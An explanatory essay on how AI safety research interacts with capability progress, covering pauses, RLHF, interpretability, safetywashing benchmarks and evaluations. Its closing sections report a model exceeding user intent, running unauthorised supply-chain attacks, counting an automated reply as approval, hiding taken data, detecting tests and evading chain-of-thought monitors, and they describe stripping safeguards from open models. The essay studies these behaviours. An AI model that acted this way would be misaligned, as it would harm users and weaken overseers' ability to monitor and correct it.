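A pause on building stronger models would not necessarily halt safety research, as some defenders of capability progress argue it would. Even research that needs frontier models could continue with the existing ones. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models and researchers could keep studying them. The proposals in a 2023 debate would also have left existing models in place. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, but still allow smaller ones, perhaps under a regulator.

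So the 2.7% is not an estimate of how much research a pause would stop. Frontier-dependent work generally needs the best model that exists, and during a pause researchers would have that model for longer. But they would lose the chance to study abilities that no model has yet. If development had stopped in 2023, for example, nobody could have tried deliberative alignment on o1, though there would also have been no o1 to make safe.

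The study's author expects that a pause would have little effect on theory and interpretability but could slow evaluations, control and scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems whose work they can't easily check). A pause does seem likely to slow discoveries about new abilities. Its effect on other work in these three subfields is less clear, since researchers still have plenty to do on a monitor that can't yet catch Astra's misbehaviour, and they don't need a stronger model to do it.

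TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. This is compatible with Anthropic's 2023 argument that careful researchers should work at the frontier, because Amodei now wants the frontier to move more slowly while they do.

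Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, similarly suggested, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten quoted in 2022, that as superintelligence came closer, developers might stop improving performance and have the world's best mathematicians analyse the systems in minute detail. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2026, when, as Rodriguez recounts, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests.

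A better objection to a pause is that computer hardware would keep improving during it, so companies could train much stronger models all at once when it ended. Astral Codex Ten explains that researchers would lose the chance to find and fix faults in a series of relatively simple systems first. The objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date, since a government could lift a longer one in steps.

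A pause would also delay stronger research assistants. In the study, capable models often did useful experimental work such as scoring and sorting answers and generating data, and future models might do whole alignment projects. But *Can we safely automate alignment research?* warns that even with a model good enough to help substantially, there may not be enough time, computing power, money or staff for the necessary work, and concludes that restraint on capability would remain extremely important. A stronger assistant is less useful to safety researchers if its makers are already using it to build a more dangerous successor.

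How much safety researchers gained from a pause would depend heavily on their access to models. Among the study's papers with identifiable models, 72.0% of the most-cited used both open and closed models, compared with 64.2% overall. Papers that used only open models made up 12.9% of the most-cited group and 25.8% overall. If this pattern reflects a real advantage, many outside researchers would benefit from broader access to models that companies have already built. Some of this work would require more than API access, as Anthropic itself argued, and companies can grant that deeper access without training new models.

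## How does safety research make AI systems more capable?

Safety research can improve a model's general capabilities as well as its safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call this side effect a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems.

Suppose a researcher tries to improve on model A and produces two new models. Model B does better than A on a safety test but is otherwise no more capable. Model C also does better on the test, but is more capable in general too. Hendrycks and Mazeika think B is more clearly an improvement, because greater intelligence could help C avoid accidents but could also make it more destructive in the wrong hands.

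A safety goal can include a capability goal. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration (being only as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Improving accuracy makes a model more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. Capability work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more robust as well as more accurate.

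### Four routes

Safety research increases capability most directly when a safety method makes the model itself more useful. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at capability researchers, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the most prominent example. It also lists work on factual accuracy and on giving a model feedback about each step of its reasoning. This side effect appeals to capability researchers, and one reason the guide gives for taking up alignment work is that it "can enable the launch of products".

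A safety researcher may also discover something about how models work that helps someone else design a better one. The better design may come much later and from another organisation, which makes the connection hard to trace.

Making a product safer can also bring in money for training stronger models, even if it doesn't make the product itself more capable. GPT-6 Cyber may sell better for this reason, since few security teams would want an agent that attacks computers outside its assignment. The sale itself doesn't change general capability, so this isn't yet an externality in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, but it can lead to the same result.

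Finally, people and tools can move from safety to capability work. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that OpenAI's safety researchers had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models while the company was developing GPT-2. Some of them later began applying RLHF to products, and that effort became a separate team.

Programmes that train safety researchers may also supply capability teams. MATS, one such programme, found that 1.4% of its alumni were working on capabilities, while 49% were working on alignment or control and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Its supporters argue that even a much higher share going into capabilities could be acceptable, because the safety field is so small. If 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers each gained 500 recruits, the ratio of capability to safety researchers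 would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The gap would still be 9,000 people, so this argument depends on an extra safety researcher mattering more than an extra capability researcher.

Estimates based on the average recruit also leave out the rare one who founds a company. Some people in the field trace DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly to efforts to get talented people interested in AI risk. If they are right, these three companies could affect AI progress more than a great many ordinary careers. Defenders of such efforts reply that the same movement created much of the expertise and public concern about the danger. They also expect new recruits to speed up AI less now that so many other people are investing in it.

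### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers originally developed RLHF for simple simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word on web pages. This is a different task from helping a user, and GPT-3 often made up facts, wrote toxic text or ignored its instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors and used three steps:

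1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and some that the contractors wrote.
2. For a set of 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked different answers from the models. A separate reward model learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered requests from a set of 31,000, and the reward model scored its answers. A learning algorithm then adjusted the model to earn higher scores, without a person having to judge each answer.

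The reward model turns rankings into numbers. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The last step trains the language model to give answers that people would probably choose.

The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, even when it had only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and the original GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of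 bias.

This doesn't mean RLHF was equivalent to making the model a hundred times larger. The contractors judged how well the answers met people's requests, and a small model can improve at that without gaining knowledge. Better prompting could achieve some of the same gain. When the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the contractors' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. RLHF also made the model worse on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the last step.

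RLHF thus mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Whether that counts as a gain in capability depends on whether we measure what experts can get from the model or what ordinary customers can. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this kind of training as a source of externalities, because users prefer smarter models and a developer who trains on their preferences tends to produce smarter ones. They suggest that safety researchers instead model more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

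### Christiano's defence

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Many people concerned about AI risk then wondered whether safety researchers had helped start a commercial race.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and still thought it had been worthwhile. More ambitious methods, such as debate, also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements, so researchers first had to get this simpler method working. It was also hard to interest people in how RLHF might eventually fail before anyone had implemented it. And he thought researchers would learn more about those failures by building the system than by arguing about it.

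Christiano considered the acceleration small. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other developers would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought that avoiding it would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make the change more abrupt when they found out. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

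In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano conceded that most follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This weakens the safety side of his case, because researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime.

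### The critics' case

Christiano's main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, thought ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed at least half of this to RLHF. Christiano found the figure absurd until he learned that Oliver was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made it an increase of 2–5%. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by 1–4 weeks. Oliver's estimate was 8–16 weeks, and on his figures RLHF's share would be at least 4–8 weeks.

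Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether OpenAI could have managed without RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He saw only a modest difference between OpenAI's earlier models text-davinci-002, trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods at the same time, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

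The InstructGPT experiment is a better comparison, and it supports Oliver's view. In 73% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the full model to a version that had learned only by imitation. Preference in a test isn't the same as commercial success, and OpenAI might have closed some of the gap with better examples. Still, "nearly as well" seems too strong.

A later comment cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that the commenter called economically unviable because it behaved so badly. This would suggest that RLHF was commercially important if Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation alone, but that was an outsider's guess.

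Christiano also argued that somebody else would have developed RLHF. He believed that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Oliver replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, so his likely actions were poor evidence of what ordinary capability researchers would have done. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* adds that few researchers were working at the cutting edge and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Under those conditions, developers can easily overlook a profitable idea for years.

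One commenter tried to use Christiano's argument against him, saying that the work had no effect if others would have done it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is right, but timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, he can take credit for two years of earlier safety research, but he also has to accept responsibility for two years of earlier use in products.

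### The estimate of less than 1%

A commenter in another forum debate estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them worried about advancing capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, since a reply credits the commenter with the early work on human feedback. He reasoned that even 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power, and that safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed things up.

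These figures imply that a safety researcher contributes less than about a third as much to capability as a capability researcher does. If the true fraction were a half, the acceleration would be about 1.5%. Even a 1% acceleration would make an advance that is ten years away arrive about five weeks sooner, which is roughly the size of the effects people were arguing about with ChatGPT.

Christiano presented this as a rough argument that people should check against particular cases. Its main weakness is the assumption that safety research consists of many small contributions. If a few ideas account for most of the progress, a single method like RLHF could matter more than everything else safety researchers produce.

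The estimate also leaves out safety-minded people's work outside safety research. In the comments on his post, Christiano said the best argument that they had done harm was their involvement in training language models, not RLHF. Training language models is deliberate capability work, so it isn't an externality of safety research. But someone deciding whether to join a company where the same people do both kinds of work has to count both.

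Christiano also disagreed with judging research by the ratio of safety to capability. He preferred a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capability to one with 1 unit of safety and no capability, although the second has the better ratio. He would instead subtract the harm caused by acceleration from the safety gain, which can be written as S − X × C, where S is the safety gain, C the acceleration and X the harm per unit of acceleration. By this measure, the first project is better when X is below 9.

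The reply was that researchers face commercial pressure and can easily convince themselves that S is high, so in practice they should aim for minimal externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this as the more cautious policy, noting that there are plenty of neglected safety problems and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. The rule is good for choosing between two equally promising projects, but less helpful for a project like RLHF, where many of the safety benefits come from the same change that makes the model useful.

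### Interpretability and new designs

Interpretability researchers don't usually set out to improve a model, so their work is more likely to affect capability through insight. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines an example that began with Anthropic's work on induction heads. These are components of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head makes the model more likely to follow the next "Marie" with "Curie".

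In December 2022, other researchers published H3, a new design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 relied largely on a state space model, which carries information forward as it processes a text and needs much less computation for long texts. Its designers used an idea from the induction-heads paper to explain how an attention model can solve a simple memory task. Hyena, a paper on a later design that built on H3, says the work would not have been possible without research like the induction-heads paper.

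This shows that capability researchers read interpretability papers and find ideas in them. Acknowledgements are often generous, though, so the researchers might have made the same advance without those papers. One commenter on the case study knew of other papers that credited interpretability for capability advances, but none that had contributed to a leading model. According to the case study, designs like H3 were also unlikely to become the state of the art. These judgements are about three years old, so they don't establish what happened to later designs.

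The same commenter warned against taking too much comfort from this record. Few new ideas of any kind last, and one that did could have a very large effect. For example, if ten designs inspired by interpretability had all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would still be 26%.

Another commenter thought interpretability was probably harmful overall because capability researchers would make more use of any discovery, since there are many more of them and their problem is easier than alignment. But if there are already many ways to improve capability, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. Whether interpretability is harmful overall therefore depends on how many good ideas each field already has, as well as how many people work in it.

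The sceptic suggested studying what models value rather than trying to work out broadly how they function. Such focused work is less likely to produce general improvements in design, but broad exploration is more likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Interpretability has had few practical successes in safety so far. If that is evidence that it is weak, it is equally a reason to doubt that it will transform capability.

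### Publish, delay or withhold?

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) concludes that the answer varies by result, depending on how much each one helps alignment compared with capability. This is sensible but hard to apply, because researchers must judge before publishing what thousands of readers might do with a result.

Publishing lets other researchers check a result, build on it and use it to make their own models safer, and it helps newcomers join the field. One interpretability researcher commenting on the case study thought these benefits currently outweighed the risk, and that barriers to sharing work would be toxic to a young field. He also welcomed capability researchers who switched to interpretability, because he thought the switch would clearly be better for alignment in expectation and wasn't convinced it would advance capabilities more than whatever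 they would otherwise have done. However, nobody can control who uses an idea once it is published, or take it back.

Delaying publication is useful mainly if nobody else is about to make the same discovery and safety researchers can use the extra time. Otherwise it just slows down other safety researchers. Delaying can also become a permanent habit if the researchers never decide what would make publication safe.

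Sharing a result privately is a compromise. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports a network across organisations whose members promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Members could still criticise one another's work, but outsiders couldn't, and students would have trouble joining. The network would also depend on promises that are hard to check, particularly when a member's employer sells AI models.

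Withholding a result completely gives the strongest protection from rivals, but it also has the greatest drawbacks, because other people may waste years repeating the work and nobody outside can find its mistakes. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought withholding was reasonable when researchers strongly suspect that a particular result would advance capabilities, and compared this with physicists who kept quiet about graphite's usefulness in nuclear reactors (the commenter wrote "graphene", presumably meaning graphite). But the commenter saw no reason to treat interpretability with more suspicion than other research.

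These options matter most for researchers outside AI companies. When a company's safety and capability teams work side by side, withholding a paper keeps the idea from competitors but not from the company's own capability staff. The company may then gain an advantage from secrecy that it describes as caution. To prevent this, it would also have to restrict the result internally, which would make it harder for staff to use the result to improve the safety of its models.

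A company can also publish a method while holding back the product. Anthropic did something like this when it held back the first version of Claude. The company learned from the model without adding to the excitement about chatbots. Holding Claude back couldn't stop another company from releasing a chatbot first, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

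## How can safety progress be told apart from capability progress?

Christiano judges a research project by subtracting the harm of faster AI progress from the gain in safety, which requires measuring the two separately. This is hard because a more capable model often does better on safety tests too. A company could train a larger model that scores higher on truthfulness, then announce safety progress without having done any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find which safety tests allow this.

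### The capabilities correlation

Their measure, the capabilities correlation, is how closely models' scores on a safety test follow their general capability. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that covered mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and other general abilities. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with a wide spread of marks wouldn't dominate.
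2. They combined each model's 12 scores into one with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, known as the first principal component. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, got 4.85, and a very small Qwen model got −7.56.
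3. They compared the models' order on this score with their order on a safety benchmark, always counting a higher safety score as safer. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

For n models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models take two safety tests:

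| Capability rank | Rank on test A | d² | Rank on test B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | 2 | | 36 |

For test A the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9, so a company could improve its result simply by training a more capable model. For test B it is 1 − (6 × 36)/120 = −0.8, so more capable models tend to do worse on it.

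The single capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The average correlation between benchmarks was 67.5%. The score leaves out most of what makes a model unusually good at one thing, so a safety test that depended on a specialised skill could look unrelated to capability because the score mainly reflects general capability.

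### Which safety tests follow capability?

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about that strongly is hardly a separate test. They counted correlations under 40% as low.

Their results from 2024 included these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
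|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
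| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | *Lacking* knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined followed capability closely. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena both measure alignment as human preference, and their high correlations fit the earlier worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, that people prefer smarter assistants. The computing power used in training predicted MT-Bench results about as well as capability did, with a correlation of 79.8%, so a developer could have raised its "alignment" score just by spending more on training.

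Small differences in the table mean little. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70%, and the estimate is even less certain because several models came from the same families. The contrast between ETHICS and sycophancy is much too large for this uncertainty to explain. More capable models appear to know better what is right, but also to flatter users more. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but warned against using it in place of a measurement.

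One reason for the warning is that similar-looking tests can give very different results. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that the accompanying text can't settle and others that it can. Scores on the unsettled questions had a correlation of −37.3% with general capability. For the others the correlation was 76.8%, since a model can answer them by reading carefully. BBQ includes these easier questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as evidence of safety.

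The strongly negative results for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, are less surprising, including those for chemistry (−81.1%) and cybersecurity (−86.0%). Ren and colleagues counted each correct answer against a model's safety, so a model that knew more was bound to score worse. The results confirm that dangerous knowledge grows with general knowledge, but they don't measure whether a model would share it.

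These figures describe models more than two years old, and a benchmark's correlation with capability can change. Researchers built ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from examples that the best models of the time got wrong. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 the correlation was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended measuring the correlations again as training methods changed.

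Repeating the study on frontier models would also require harder capability tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits, so no later model can score higher. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen test material in training, a problem known as contamination, and built a newer version of the test.

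OpenAI's recent models don't show a steady direction either. The company found that GPT-5.6 was more capable than GPT-5.5 but had a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. It found that Astra, which is more capable still, did this less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models are too few for a useful correlation, but the reversal suggests that how a developer trains a model can matter more than the general trend.

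### What the correlation can't show

The main objection to this method is that a correlation across models doesn't show what any particular safety technique does. Models from different companies differ in size, data, budget and much else. A rich company might train stronger models and also pay for more safety work, so safety and capability would rise together even if neither caused the other. To learn what a technique does, researchers have to apply it to one model and compare that model's safety and capability test scores before and after.

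The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of its answers, but only 60% are right. Its score is (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33. The first term comes from poor calibration and the second from uncertainty about which answers are right. If a researcher trains the same model to assign 60% instead, the first term falls to zero and the score improves to 0.24. All of the improvement comes from better calibration, because the model still gets 60% of its answers right.

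A second model that gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.09, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, which measures only calibration, had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score is therefore reasonable for testing a calibration technique on one model, but poor for deciding which of two models is better calibrated.

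Ren and colleagues argue against relying on researchers to hold the model constant, because such norms tend to erode. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted inputs proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards measures that didn't. If a popular safety test rewards capability, there will be pressure to improve the score in the easiest way. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer tests like the calibration error, which remove the influence of capability by design. Their argument is a good reason to choose such tests for public rankings, where companies compete, but finding out whether a technique worked still requires a before-and-after comparison.

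A property that improves with capability may still matter. Ren and colleagues argued that if truthfulness improves as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth won't solve. That is sensible, provided the improvement is large and comes early enough. A rank correlation can't show how large the improvement is, because it compares only the order of the models' scores. If five models gave dangerous medical advice in 10.0%, 9.9%, 9.8%, 9.7% and 9.6% of cases, from least to most capable, the correlation between capability and safety would be a perfect 1, but patients would be hardly any safer. For this reason, Ren and colleagues also looked at the slope, which is how much the safety score changes as capability rises.

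A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good either, as they acknowledged. A test scored by coin toss would have almost no correlation.

### The gap between safeguarded and unsafeguarded models

A model may know how to do something dangerous but refuse to help with it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure the knowledge and the refusals separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They studied models released for anyone to download and modify.

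For each model they measured two things. Accuracy was its share of correct answers on WMDP, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance was the share of openly dangerous requests that it helped with, as judged by another language model. They multiplied the two to estimate what they called effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

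The safety gap is this figure for a model without its safeguards minus the figure for the same model with them. Because the two versions differ only in their safeguards, the comparison avoids much of the trouble with correlations across different models.

In Meta's Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If we assume compliance of 5% with safeguards and 95% without them for both sizes, the gap in accuracy times compliance is 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.77 for the largest.

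With their safeguards on, most models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer that tested only the finished product would have seen roughly constant safety. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied with many more dangerous requests even before anyone modified it. Dombrowski and colleagues also found a widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. They concluded that the safeguards mostly suppressed dangerous capabilities rather than removing them.

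It is better to report both figures than only the gap between them, because the gap is easy to misread. It is zero for a model released with no safeguards, and also for a model that refuses nothing because it knows nothing dangerous. A large gap means that the safeguards are blocking a lot of dangerous capability, which is good while they last and bad if someone can remove them.

Dombrowski and colleagues described their estimate as a proxy. They couldn't safely publish a test of real weapons instructions, and a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Guessing also inflates the scores, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right. Corrected for guessing, accuracy rose from 40% to 80% between the smallest model and the largest, instead of from 55% to 85%, so knowledge roughly doubled.

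### GPT-6 Astra's mixed results

Outsiders can't remove the safeguards from a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but the developer can let a trusted tester switch some of them off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested Astra this way.

Astra's hacking ability clearly rose. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences but no human defenders and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took over its target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

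OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last step and had Astra and Sol each write a new last step, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

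Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks. The objection seems right for rare and serious failures, because a model could behave well in tens of thousands of ordinary coding tasks and still misbehave in an unusual situation, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

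The flag counts also depend on the monitor, which judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI's tests of monitorability ask a second model what Astra did, and vary what that second model can see. The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything gets 0.

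Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor saw only the reasoning, and generally lower when it saw both reasoning and actions. OpenAI attributed most of the reasoning-only drop to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions, but part of this gain isn't reassuring. In one test where both models took confidential figures, Astra hid them in more obvious places.

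Lower monitorability could make Astra look better behaved than it is. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37% of Astra's, about 90 incidents by each model would produce the reported 73 and 34 flags. Detection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Astra also did better when OpenAI checked what it had done. In simulated office work full of opportunities for mistakes, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. The improvement is smaller in the product, where OpenAI gives both models instructions on when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the rates in the simulation were 8.0% and 3.0%.

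Astra may also have behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the remaining tasks could include some where a model detected the test and its written reasoning didn't show it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, saw such signs in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

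AISI's results on unauthorised attacks moved in the opposite direction from the flags. AISI gave models difficult security tasks in a simulation that appeared to give them internet access by accident, and checked whether they attacked software projects outside the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The filters that normally block this activity were off, and no real system was at risk. As in the other tests, Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

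This comparison mixes safety with capability, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose Astra and Sol had each tried in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in about 97%, they would have completed attacks in 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, even though they were equally willing. There is some reason to think willingness rose too, since AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, not just that it finished more attacks. But Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

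In results AISI supplied for the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. After AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). These instructions prevented most of the attacks, but people who deploy an agent can't be expected to list everything it must not do.

### Why there is no single safety score

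OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and that its monitorability has decreased. Both findings can be true. If they were combined with AISI's results into one number, whether Astra came out safer overall would depend on arbitrary choices.

Astra had 0.47 times as many serious flags as Sol and 4.6 times the rate of completed attacks. The geometric mean of these two ratios is √(0.47 × 4.6), or about 1.5, so Astra looks more dangerous than Sol. If we add the office test, where Astra's rate of harmful outcomes was 0.18 times Sol's, the mean falls to about 0.7 and Astra looks safer, though neither model has changed. A company that chooses its own tests could likewise make its model look safer by adding tests on which it does well.

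Weighting the tests by importance wouldn't solve this, because nobody knows how many deleted files are as bad as one attack on a widely used software project. The tests also cover different conditions, since the flags came from ordinary work inside OpenAI, while AISI's runs combined a hard task, missing filters and an apparent accident with internet access. Estimating total risk from both would require knowing how often customers' agents will face each situation and how often the normal safeguards will fail.

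Monitorability is harder still to include because it affects the detection of harm rather than being a kind of harm itself. It also affects how far overseers can trust the other measurements. A fall in monitorability might do no damage in a model that never misbehaves, but it would make the model's good behaviour harder to confirm. OpenAI cautions that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid the monitors. These tests show what Astra can do, but there is much less evidence about what it would do without that instruction.

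Some of the lost monitorability is also a gain in capability. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Following instructions is normally a useful skill, but here a model could use it to shape the text its overseers rely on. Astra could also solve many more problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to examine.

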